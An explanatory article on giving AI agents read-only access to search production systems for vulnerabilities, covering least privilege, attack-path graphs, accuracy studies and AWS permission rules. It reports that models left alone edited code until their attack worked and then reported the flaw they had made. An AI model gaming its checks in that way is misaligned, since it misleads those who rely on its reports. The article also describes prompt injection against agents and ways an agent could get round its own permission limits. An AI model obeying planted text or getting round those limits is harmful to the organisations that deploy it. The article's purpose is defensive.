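# AI agents that look for vulnerabilities in production systems without the right to change them

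## What it means to look for weaknesses without the right to change systems

A company that runs its services on rented cloud computers can give an AI agent an account that can only list the company's servers, settings and access rules. If the agent finds a rule that lets anyone on the internet open a storage area full of customer invoices, it can report where the storage area is, quote the rule and explain the danger. It cannot close the storage area, because its account lacks permission to edit access rules and the cloud platform would refuse the request. The invoices stay public until someone with that permission acts on the report.

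Denying the agent the right to change systems protects the company from one sort of accident, in which the agent misjudges something and breaks a live system, but it also delays fixes. How good this trade-off is depends mostly on how reliably the agent can be kept from changing anything while it looks, and on how long the invoices have to wait for a fix.

### The basic terms

The production environment, or production, is the live systems and data that an organisation's users depend on. Many organisations also keep a staging environment, a separate copy of the production set-up on which they test changes. A vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The open storage area is a misconfiguration, a vulnerability in how the company set up the system rather than in its code. A single scanning rule from the US National Institute of Standards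 and Technology (NIST) covers both "software flaws, and improper configurations", in the wording reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW RA-5*.

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. For the agent in the example, one tool might list storage areas and another print an access rule.

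Read-only access is permission to examine a system but not to change its state. The agent may still write its report to a separate system, such as the security team's ticket queue. An agent or account that may only examine systems is a reader, and one that may change them is an actuator.

The restriction is set in the account's permissions, not in the agent's instructions. If a company instead gave an agent full permissions and told it to change nothing, the agent would usually comply, but that is a weaker guarantee. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, training a model never to do something makes the act improbable, and how improbable depends on the input; a check that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit. A platform that checks the account's permissions and finds none for editing refuses every time, barring bugs in the platform.

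Scope means the systems an agent is authorised to use and the actions it is authorised to take for a task. It can be narrower than the permissions of the account the agent uses. If a company asks the agent to examine the billing servers, but the account can also read the payroll servers' settings, nothing technical stops the agent from reading those settings, even though they are outside its scope.

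In a prompt injection, someone places text in data an agent reads, and the agent treats it as instructions. An attacker who can add a comment to a settings file might write that the security team has already reviewed an open storage area and that auditors should leave it out of their reports. Agents often need directions in the material they examine, so they can't simply ignore them all. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one entry in a project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another, and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. They say the difference between a useful adjustment and an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Current agents lack good ways to tell where a piece of text came from.

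Software that searches for vulnerabilities is much older than agents. A conventional scanner runs a fixed list of checks. NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, includes a provision that requires organisations to update that list as new vulnerabilities come to light. Another provision calls for correlating the output of scanning tools to detect routes that run through several vulnerabilities and several machines. Such a route, from an attacker's starting point to a target, is called an attack path. With a scanner, piecing the path together is a separate job done after the scan. An agent chooses each query after reading the result of the last one, so it can find an open storage area, notice a password in one of the files, and then look up which server accepts that password. Because the agent chooses its queries as it goes, nobody can specify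 beforehand exactly what it will read, and a second run of the same task may take another route.

### Five steps and the permissions they need

The work of dealing with a weakness breaks into five steps, and each needs a different permission.

| Step | In the storage example | Permission needed | Changes production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find the rule that opens the storage area to everyone | Read settings, access rules and logs in production | No |
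| Validate | Confirm that an outsider can fetch an invoice | Often only read access; sometimes the right to attempt an attack, in staging or in production | Sometimes |
| Write a fix | Draft a corrected access rule | Read code and configuration; write to a draft copy | No |
| Approve | Check the draft and accept it | Authority to accept a proposed change | No |
| Deploy | Put the corrected rule into force | Write access to production | Yes |

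Deployment is the only step that has to change production, but validation can change it too. Validation means establishing whether a finding (one reported weakness, with its location and the evidence for it) is real and exploitable. Someone outside the company can confirm that strangers can read the invoices by requesting one without logging in, which alters no invoice. But if the access rule also seems to let strangers upload files, the settings are strong evidence of that, while direct proof requires an upload, which changes production. Testing on a staging copy avoids the change, but the copy has to match the original.

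Remediation, the removal of a weakness, consists of drafting a fix and deploying it. Read-only access prevents only the deployment, so it is less restrictive than it seems when people use "fixing" to mean both steps. The agent that found the open storage area could draft the corrected rule and attach it to the report without gaining any authority over the storage area.

Approving a change does not alter production by itself, but an organisation may use software that deploys changes automatically once somebody approves them. An agent with the right to approve changes then effectively has write access to production. NIST's provisions on least privilege address the general problem that, when a program runs with higher privileges than the people who start it, those people may indirectly gain more privilege than the organisation assigned to them. Showing that an account is read-only therefore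 requires checking what its actions can trigger as well as what it may do directly.

### Where the restriction comes from

The reasoning behind read-only access comes from shared computers and commercial bookkeeping, and is decades older than AI agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for machines that many people use at once. One is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their first reason is that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from deliberate attacks. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused if few programs hold it. In the storage example, if the invoices vanish one night, the company can largely rule out an agent whose account could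 not delete them.

Another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Needham with this observation in 1973. Different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

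Least privilege alone does not justify making agents read-only. It limits an agent to the permissions its job requires, but it does not determine what the job should be. An agent assigned to both find and fix weaknesses can therefore satisfy least privilege and still be able to change the system without a second party's approval. The argument for splitting the job has to come from the principle of separation.

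In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend setting an account's permissions by listing what it may do and refusing everything else. If the administrator forgets an entry, the account gets a refusal and somebody soon notices, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions grants access and may go unnoticed. They also ask how one would establish whether a user, O'Hara, could ever reach a certain file. Checking O'Hara's present permissions is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change them, or change who can change them. A reader that can edit its own account's permissions is therefore an actuator, because it can grant itself the right to change the system.

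Separation of duties, the business version of the two-key rule, means that no single party controls every step of a sensitive process. In a purchasing department, for example, the employee who orders goods does not also authorise the payment. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, brought such commercial practices into computer security. They objected that most discussion in the field dealt with disclosure, the military's concern, whereas businesses care most about the integrity of their data. The paper drew enough attention that professional and government bodies held a workshop on integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

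Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. In their terms, read-only access is an integrity measure because it prevents an agent from modifying systems directly. It does little to prevent release, since an agent that can read every access rule in a company holds information an attacker would value highly.

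*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a program can misuse its authority without any fault in its own code. Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

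Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

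An actuator that reads text from outsiders is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six national agencies, applies his term "confused deputy" to agents. A reader cannot repeat the compiler's mistake, because it has no permission to write, but it can end up in the user's position. If a reader's report names a system to alter, and an actuator alters it on the actuator's own authority without checking the request, the reader has changed production through the actuator.

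NIST turned these ideas into controls. Its control on least privilege applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, which can include an agent. The control on separation of duties lets each organisation specify which duties to separate, so it does not require finding to be kept apart from fixing. The control on scanning requires both scanning and remediation within set response times, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 RA-5*. An organisation could comply with all three controls whether it separates finding from fixing or combines them.

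The stated purpose of separating duties is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". Two clerks, for example, would have to conspire before they could steal. But if the agent that reads a system and the agent that changes it are built on the same language model, they may not need to collude, since the same misleading comment could fool both. This is an inference from the logic of the control, but it suggests that giving the agents separate accounts does not automatically create two independent checks.

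The scanning control also calls for privileged access to selected systems because it makes scanning more thorough. FedRAMP's *Risk Assessment*, from the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, carries the same requirement from a catalogue release last modified in May 2026. Privileged access need not include permission to make changes. An account that can read every setting on a server is highly privileged, but may still be unable to change one. SPARTA's *RA-5(5)*, guidance on the security of space systems, accepts that some assessments need elevated access for meaningful coverage, and advises keeping the scanner's credentials read-only where possible.

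### Why agents make an old rule harder to apply

Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android, where an app performs a fixed set of tasks, its developer declares the permissions it needs, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent is given a task in words and works out its actions as it goes, so the analyst has no fixed program to inspect.

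Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a browser agent in a software project rather than a security agent in production. A user tells the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in the project or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks the same agent to summarise the issue, it should lose the permission to write. The safe course is to erase what the agent has read so far and work out a new policy, but this loses useful context. If the context is kept, untrusted text remains in the agent's memory and may influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open research problem and propose formal policy languages that would make it possible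 to calculate how each new permission changes the agent's overall privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed in 1975 that changing permissions while programs run makes a protection system much more complex.

If an agent may never change production systems, nobody has to predict which changes a task will require, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may read. For example, finding out whether an outsider could reach the customer database might require only the network settings, or it might also require application code, access logs or the contents of the open storage area, depending on what the agent finds along the way. The company can grant all of this access in advance, or it can grant little and have the agent stop to ask whenever it needs more. Stopping to ask gives up much of the agent's advantage over a scanner, so the company is constantly tempted to grant broad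 read access, which leaves the agent with an account that can read nearly everything even though it can't change anything.

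## What an agent can examine by reading alone, and how it produces findings

An agent that can read nearly everything has a lot of material to examine, most of it describing systems that work as intended. To produce a finding, the agent has to identify something an attacker could use and show how. Its success depends partly on what it reads, because each kind of material reveals some weaknesses but not others.

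### What there is to read

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work. Some agents put raw material such as code or log entries straight into the model's prompt, while others first retrieve the parts that look relevant or summarise long output. Agents that retrieve or summarise can therefore leave out lines that they have permission to read, so the model never sees them.

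An agent can learn from source code how a program handles input from outsiders. For example, it can follow a web request from the function that receives it to the database query, and notice that nothing checks whether the customer asking for an invoice owns it. But it can't tell from the code whether the company still runs that version or has put a firewall in front of it. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and tooling over the code of one production system. They found that models overstate how serious a flaw is when they cannot see every protective measure around it.

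Some flaws are also hard to spot by reading, particularly in C and other low-level languages. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an account of how the network company scans its own code, credits the largest improvement in quality to a sandbox, an isolated space where agents compile pieces of the code and try to crash them. This testing goes beyond reading but requires no rights over production.

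In infrastructure definition files, engineers describe the servers, networks and permissions they want, and a tool builds them from that description. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) lists typical flaws in such files, including passwords written into the text, empty passwords, and accounts with administrator rights by default. The files record what the engineers intended, so if somebody opened a port by hand during an outage, only the live settings show it.

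Live cloud settings show which ports are open and which storage areas are public at the moment of reading, but not why. *JAF* (2026) gives the example of a distributed storage system that needs privileged disk access on the machines that do its work, but not on the machines through which administrators log in. The setting looks the same in both places. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) cites a controlled study of more than 1,000 storage areas in which over 80% of the default alerts about public access were false.

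An agent can learn from identity and access rules what each account may do, including whether it may change its own permissions, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about O'Hara. But if a rule lets an account read a store called "app-settings", the agent can't tell from the rule what the store contains or whether the account ever opens it.

An agent can use logs to answer the last question. Goldberg and Engelberg mention KubeGuard, a system that reads the logs of running software and proposes narrower permissions. Logs contain only past events that somebody configured the system to record, so they hold no trace of a route that no attacker has tried yet. They also contain text that outsiders chose, such as the web addresses they requested, so an attacker could hide a prompt injection there.

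A software inventory lists the packages on a system and their versions. An agent can quickly compare it with published lists of vulnerable versions, but many of the resulting alarms don't matter. Goldberg and Engelberg cite a manual study of 60 projects, in which up to 73.3% of those with outdated packages were not exposed to the flaws. They also cite a study that found a call path to a vulnerable function in fewer than 1% of the packages in Maven, a large collection of Java software. The comparison also misses unpublished flaws, including all the mistakes in the company's own code.

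Cloud platforms can copy a server's disk, and an agent can then examine the copy on another machine. The copy includes whatever is on the disk, such as a private key that an engineer left in a home folder or a library that somebody installed by hand and never added to the inventory. It doesn't include open network connections, later changes to the disk or, normally, what the server had in memory. Published results for AI agents come mostly from code and, to a lesser extent, from cloud settings, so any estimate of how well an agent would do with a disk copy is a guess.

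### From material to findings

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, feeds it material and stores its results. Most harnesses for finding vulnerabilities take similar steps but divide them up differently.

The agent first builds an inventory of the system's parts and how they connect. In Cloudflare's harness, three agents map each code repository in parallel, describing its architecture and listing the kinds of attack worth trying. About ten kinds are built in, and the agents can add others to suit the code. For live infrastructure, the inventory lists servers, stores, accounts and the connections between them. Goldberg and Engelberg assemble this inventory from all the security products a company uses.

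The next step is to collect candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities that have yet to be confirmed. Cloudflare assigns one agent to each kind of attack and tunes it to over-report, because a weakness that looks harmless may later turn out to be part of an exploit chain. To limit how much the model reads, the harness in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study first searches for crude text patterns and passes on only the files that match, about 150 in their case.

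The agent then traces each candidate to see whether an attacker could use it. Goldberg and Engelberg's agent writes a hypothesis about how the attack would work, looks for evidence, and revises the hypothesis based on what it finds. In their running example, a commercial security product has reported a firewall rule that admits administrative connections from any address, and rated the finding high. The agent looks up what the rule applies to and finds only load balancers (machines that spread incoming traffic over several servers), all of them internal. This means that nobody can get through from the internet, but somebody already inside the network still can, so the agent lowers the rating to medium rather than dismissing the finding.

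Two of their rules for weighing evidence matter for any agent that only reads. A query that returns nothing doesn't count as evidence of safety, because the company may never have collected the data. The agent also needs more evidence to raise a rating than to lower it. One observed protection is enough to lower it, but raising it takes positive evidence that the problem is worse in this system and a check that no other safeguard blocks an attack. If a wrongly lowered rating can lead to a breach and a wrongly raised one takes up an analyst's afternoon, this seems backwards. A possible defence is that every finding in their study started out rated high, so there was more overstatement to correct than understatement.

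A second stage then challenges the findings that survive. Cloudflare found that a model left to itself will edit the source code until its attack works, then report the flaw it created. In Cloudflare's harness, ordinary program code therefore checks that the files named in a finding exist. A separate agent, which cannot submit findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Every confirmed finding needs a demonstration that runs against the unmodified code. A different model later judges the finding again, which partly addresses the concern that two agents built on the same model will make the same mistake.

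The challenge discards some real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the models each reviewed their own reports in a fresh session and rejected 1,232 in total. A later review judged 680 of those to be true, though some duplicated reports the same model had kept in the same run. Excluding these duplicates, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and defects and rejected 455, or about one in ten of those they had found.

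### Joining weaknesses into a path

A public web server runs under a role, a set of permissions that the cloud platform grants to the server. The role lets the server read a settings store that contains a deployment credential. The company's release software uses this credential to update the application, but the credential can also alter the customer database. So anyone who takes over the web server can read the credential and use it to change or delete customer records.

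As a graph, with a node for each thing and an arrow for each link an attacker could follow:

```
internet
   |  can send requests to
   v
web server  -- may write to -->  log archive
   |  may read
   v
settings store
   |  holds
   v
deployment credential
   |  may alter
   v
customer database
```

A reachability search finds the path mechanically. It starts with a set containing only the internet. Each round adds every node that an arrow leads to from a node already in the set, and the search stops when a round adds nothing.

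| Round | Nodes added | Link followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internet | Starting point |
| 1 | Web server | Accepts public requests |
| 2 | Settings store, log archive | The server's role may read the store and write to the archive |
| 3 | Deployment credential | The store holds it |
| 4 | Customer database | The credential may alter it |

The log archive doesn't lead to any other node, so the search goes no further from there. If the search records the previous node each time it adds a new one, it can trace the path back from the database and print all of it. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it stays fast even with many thousands of nodes.

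A scanner that checks each setting alone finds nothing wrong here. The server accepts only web traffic, as a web server should. The store isn't public. The credential needs to be able to alter the database to do its job, and the database accepts no connections from the internet. Adding stricter checks of the same sort doesn't help much. Suppose a second company has the same two settings stores as the first, one containing the credential and the other only display preferences. The only difference is that the second company's web server reads the harmless store, while its release software reads the other. Each company has a server that may read one store, a store that contains a credential, and a credential that can alter a database. A check that looks at the server's role without looking inside the store gives both companies the same result, though only the first has a problem.

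The search itself needs no language model. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes older tools that do similar work, including MulVAL, which derives attack paths from logical rules that people have to write by hand for each environment, and KubeHound, which builds a graph from offline copies of a system's configuration. An agent is most useful for adding arrows that no list of permissions contains. For example, it can infer from an entry's name, without reading the value, that the store holds a deployment credential, and then find in the release software which database account the credential belongs to. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) covers ATAG, a system that extends MulVAL by having an agent read unstructured text to find such arrows.

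A path in the graph does not prove that an attack would work. The first arrow means only that outsiders can send requests to the server. To take it over, they would need a flaw in its software, which the agent would have to find separately. The search also treats any single arrow as sufficient for the next step. If the database accepts the credential only from certain addresses, the attacker must also control a machine at one of them, but a plain reachability search will report a path that a firewall may block. MulVAL's rules can require several conditions at once, which is one reason to write them despite the work involved.

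Another way to get the arrows is to record which services exchange traffic, as the system in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* does. This excludes paths that exist only in theory. But traffic records alone would miss the path in the example, because the web server has never used the credential on the database and won't until an attacker makes it do so.

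In Goldberg and Engelberg's study of 9,967 findings from eight real production environments, the decisive fact lay outside the setting that triggered the finding about half the time. This is the best available evidence that combining facts from different places matters on live infrastructure, though the study concerns rating known findings rather than discovering new attack paths.

Ranking and reporting come last. The usual severity ratings are a poor guide for ranking findings, since each of 599 scanner rules gave all its findings the same severity across the same environments. Goldberg and Engelberg's agent changed three in four ratings, mostly lowering them. Within a single company, it often raised some findings from a rule and lowered others. Cloudflare's judging agent looks up how the company deploys the code, and separates flaws that an attacker can exploit now from those that are real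 but that an attacker can't reach. By June 2026, Cloudflare's discovery harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 survived the challenge. Another harness's findings brought the total to 13,841. After Cloudflare removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 that were misdirected or posed little risk, 7,245 went to engineers.

### The UK government exercise

In 2026 nine UK government organisations tried this kind of analysis on their own code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly, in-person sessions in which teams got access to frontier models and built their own tooling, with help from specialists at the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units in which model providers charge for text. That is about £32 a finding, excluding salaries.

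The teams settled on three designs:

- One passed each repository through six agents in turn (triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary), each of which challenged the one before. In one case an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line by hand.
- Another ran conventional scanners first and gave the model their ranked output as leads. The model read the source code, joined individual findings into attack paths, and then confirmed which were viable.
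- A third department wrote up what it had learned from auditing hundreds of services as five sets of reusable instructions, so that different people could run the same review on every repository.

Cloudflare, by contrast, succeeded without starting from scanners. Its agents had one available for a month and never used it. The two experiences don't necessarily conflict, because a ranked list of leads may well help a team with a few weeks and a limited budget more than a company that can afford to have agents read everything.

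One critical finding concerned an automated workflow in the repository of an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed code change, and the workflow would copy text from the comment into a step that executed it. The usual protections against unknown contributors didn't apply because the comment, not the proposed change, triggered the workflow. An attacker could have run code on the machine that carried out the workflow and possibly taken the secrets available there. As with Hardy's compiler, a program used its own authority on an outsider's input. An agent can find this kind of flaw by reading alone, because the trigger, the copying and the execution are all visible in the workflow's definition.

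The agents examined only public code, not live infrastructure. The Centre chose public repositories partly because departments could share them with model providers with little further review. Cloud settings and access rules would be harder to share. The 407 include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had other protections against. The Centre plans a second phase that extends to closed-source systems.

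### How often findings hold up

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected the published evidence up to 7 November 2026 on how well AI systems find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. They rate each result on two scales. One measures autonomy by the work that remains for a person:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
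| A2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, though a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target with no human intervention |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods |

The other scale measures correctness, meaning precision, the share of a system's delivered results that prove right. At C0 most results are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right. At C2 the system is right as often as an expert, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published an expert's rate. At C3 it meets the same standard on code that experts had already examined for years.

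For discovery and validation, Lbath and colleagues place the best publicly available systems at A4 and C2. They place Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, at A4 and C3. Their main evidence is that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 of its findings. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports that Anthropic itself assessed a small number of the 1,752. All of them came from the 6,202 findings, out of 23,019, that the model had rated high or critical, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest. Although 1,587 were real, only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, were in fact high or critical. A team that receives such reports can mostly trust that a flaw exists, but has much less reason to trust the severity rating.

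VulnCheck, a security company, doubts a later version of the figure because Anthropic's public ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where five reports from the model turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Neither point alone weakens the figure much, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and five reports are few compared with 1,752. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users, but for now outsiders have to take the figure on trust.

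The open-weight results matter to a company that wants to examine its own production systems, because it can download such a model and run it in-house without sending settings or access rules to a provider. Lbath and colleagues also place these models at A4 and C2, citing Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, in which 94.5% of the security reports from one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true, the best result among the 24 combinations tested. An earlier version of the model had more false reports (26.3% against 5.5%) but also found more real flaws (an average of 69 a run against 50). GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had 15.0% false reports but found 121 real flaws a run, so a security team might well prefer it.

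Precision doesn't measure what an agent missed. Lbath and colleagues chose it because a reviewer can check every delivered result, whereas nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Galea Curmi and Wilde's data give an upper limit on the share found. Across all combinations they confirmed 265 distinct security flaws, and the best combination, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) in two runs. The true share is lower if there are flaws that no model found. Cloudflare declines to claim a rate of missed flaws, but reports that a single run of its early version found about half of what several runs found together. A single run that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

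*SoK* is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the reading and scoring behind it. Two of its authors scored 16 categories themselves and at first agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for 10 of them. After they tightened the rules and had the agents rescore everything, agreement rose to 15 of 16.

Lbath and colleagues leave out network configuration because it has no comparable check of correctness. This is a more serious limitation for anyone running a read-only agent in production. Their figures cover only software flaws, so they miss cases such as a web server that can reach a customer database through a settings store, where all the software may be working as designed.

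The closest evidence for that kind of problem again comes from Goldberg and Engelberg. They used read-only queries to compare the decisive fact behind each verdict with the live cloud environment, and it matched in 99.4% of the cases the queries could settle. But both authors work for a security vendor, and the queries could not settle every case. Of 7,243 findings with a recoverable record of the investigation, 2,471 depended on facts in other products or policies that a cloud platform can't confirm. A correct fact also doesn't guarantee a correct rating. And since the agent only re-rated findings that commercial scanners had already raised, the 99.4% doesn't show how many paths like the one to the customer database it would have found by itself.

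## How the permission to change things is withheld

An agent that finds the public storage area might well conclude that closing it would be helpful. A company can block the agent from doing so at five points between the model and the production systems, though none of these controls offers much protection if the agent can alter it.

| Layer | What it stops | Who must not be able to alter it |
|---|---|---|
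| Identity and credentials | The agent acting with somebody else's rights, or with a stolen key long after the theft | The agent and the people who give it tasks |
| Access policy of the cloud, cluster or database | Any request for which the account lacks permission | The agent, and every account it can use or create |
| Tools | Many requests outside the task, before they reach the platform | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads |
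| Sandbox and outgoing network rules | Code that the agent runs from reaching other machines | The agent and the code it runs |
| Logs | Nothing in advance, but they preserve the evidence | The agent and every actuator |

The access policy is the main safeguard against changes by the agent, because the platform checks every request against it, whichever program sent the request. The other layers mostly limit the damage if the policy contains a mistake.

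### The agent's own account

An agent that an engineer starts under their own login can do whatever the engineer can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and having services refuse any agent or key that is missing from a central register. In July 2026, Microsoft also recommended giving each agent a named human owner and a written statement of its purpose.

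Both also recommend that access expire. A thief who steals a key that lasts an hour can use it for at most an hour, but can still read everything it gives access to in that time. Microsoft suggests putting the time limit on the agent's rights and keeping its identity stable so that people can track it.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* shows what happens without this layer. The company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, spent six months on AI agents, mostly chat assistants for staff. Several held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and often copied them for use elsewhere. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it. For a read-only agent, that should be only an upper limit, since the agent shouldn't be able to change anything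 even when an administrator starts it.

### The rule for effective permissions

A separate account is no protection if it has administrator rights. What the account can do depends on the platform's access policy, and on a large cloud platform several policies apply to the same request. The basic rule is:

```
E = (R ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) \ D
```

Each letter stands for a set of permissions, and each permission allows an action on a particular resource, such as reading the invoice store's access rule.

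- E is what the account can actually do.
- R is what its role grants.
- B is the permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator puts on the role.
- O is the limit that the organisation puts on all its accounts.
- S is the limit that applies to one session, set when the agent collects its temporary credentials.
- D is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

If the company hasn't set one of the limits, that limit excludes nothing. A limit can only take permissions away. The security company Snyk demonstrates this with a user who has a boundary but no role or other grant. When the user tries to list storage areas on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the platform denies the request.

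Suppose the company in the storage example creates a small AWS role for its agent. The role may list storage areas, describe servers and use every storage action whose name begins with "Get". That last grant is careless, because the "Get" actions can read the files in a storage area as well as its settings. During an outage, an engineer gives the role permission to stop servers and forgets to remove it. The boundary allows listing, describing and the "Get" actions. The company has set no organisation or session limit, so O and S drop out. It explicitly denies permission to read files, earlier versions of files, or secrets.

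| Action | In R? | In B? | In D? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List storage areas | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Read a storage area's access rule | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Describe servers | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Read an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read an earlier version of an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Stop a server | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read a secret | No | No | Yes | Refused |
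| Change a storage area's access rule | No | No | No | Refused |
| Edit its own role | No | No | No | Refused |

The boundary blocks any permission an engineer forgot to remove. If someone grants access carelessly, the denials block it. AWS treats reading earlier versions of a file as a separate action from reading the current one, so each action needs its own denial. An administrator who denied only reading current versions would leave last month's invoices readable.

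### Where the provider's rule is more complicated

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* confirms that a role's effective permissions are the intersection of its own policy, the boundary and the organisation's policy, and that an explicit denial in any of them overrides a grant. But some resources, including storage areas and secrets, can have their own policies naming who may use them, and the expression above leaves these out. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that the platform takes the union of the grants in these policies and the role's own grants.

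Some of these grants also escape the boundary. AWS (2025), in a draft for its European cloud, distinguishes a resource policy that names a role from one that names a single session of that role. The boundary limits the first kind but not the second. For most resources within one account, the fuller rule is therefore:

```
E = (O ∩ (((R ∪ P) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T)) \ D
```

Here P is what resources grant to the agent's role, and T is what they grant directly to its current session.

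This is why denying access to secrets in the example is useful, even though neither the role nor the boundary allowed the agent to read them. If a developer adds a rule to a secret that gives the agent's session access, the secret enters T and only D keeps the agent out. AWS gives a similar example with an employee, Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a log store but doesn't mention secrets. A colleague can therefore give him access to a secret by editing its policy, but can't do the same for the log store.

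The same gap exists for changes. A developer could let the agent's session upload files to a storage area, and nothing in the table would prevent it. Listing every possible change in D would be tedious, and the list would go out of date. AWS also lets an administrator deny every action except those on a list, A. D is then everything outside A, so if A contains only the reads the agent needs, E can never contain anything else, whatever permissions other people grant.

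The agent must not be able to edit the policies that limit its permissions. In an AWS example, an administrator called María lets Zhang create user accounts, but denies him permission to edit the boundary policies that cap what users can do, or to remove anyone's boundary. AWS points out that Zhang can still create a user with access to storage that he can't open. An agent that can create accounts or switch to a stronger role can therefore get around its own limits without editing them.

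Kubernetes runs applications across a cluster of machines. Its standard role system gives an account every permission that any of its roles grants, and it has no permission boundaries or deny rules, so a careless grant takes effect at once. In a database, the administrator can let the agent's login run queries but not insert, update or delete records. The cloud role doesn't restrict that login, so an agent with a carefully limited cloud role can still change customer records if its database login allows it.

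### Two ready-made roles

AWS supplies ready-made policies, and two of them look suitable for an agent that should only read. One, SecurityAudit, is for software that checks how a company has set up its account. VMware asks customers to attach it and describes it as access to security configuration metadata. The policy also allows access to the templates from which a company builds its infrastructure, and engineers sometimes write passwords into them. Data Theorem's *Overview of AWS SecurityAudit Role* therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that the role cannot read any data.

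The other AWS policy, *ReadOnlyAccess*, is much broader. It lets an agent read rows from Amazon's managed Cassandra databases, fetch the results of data queries, and retrieve the stored memories of other AI agents. It also lets the agent read files in storage areas, including every invoice. ReadOnlyAccess is therefore too broad for the example company, which could reasonably start with SecurityAudit instead.

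AWS can change either policy without asking the customer. ReadOnlyAccess was at version 185 on 18 May 2026 and, according to AWS, at version 188 by 21 July. Most updates presumably add read permissions for new services, but they can go wrong. The security company Tenable recalls an update that gave AWS's support staff permission to read files in customers' storage, through a role that exists in every account. AWS quickly reversed it.

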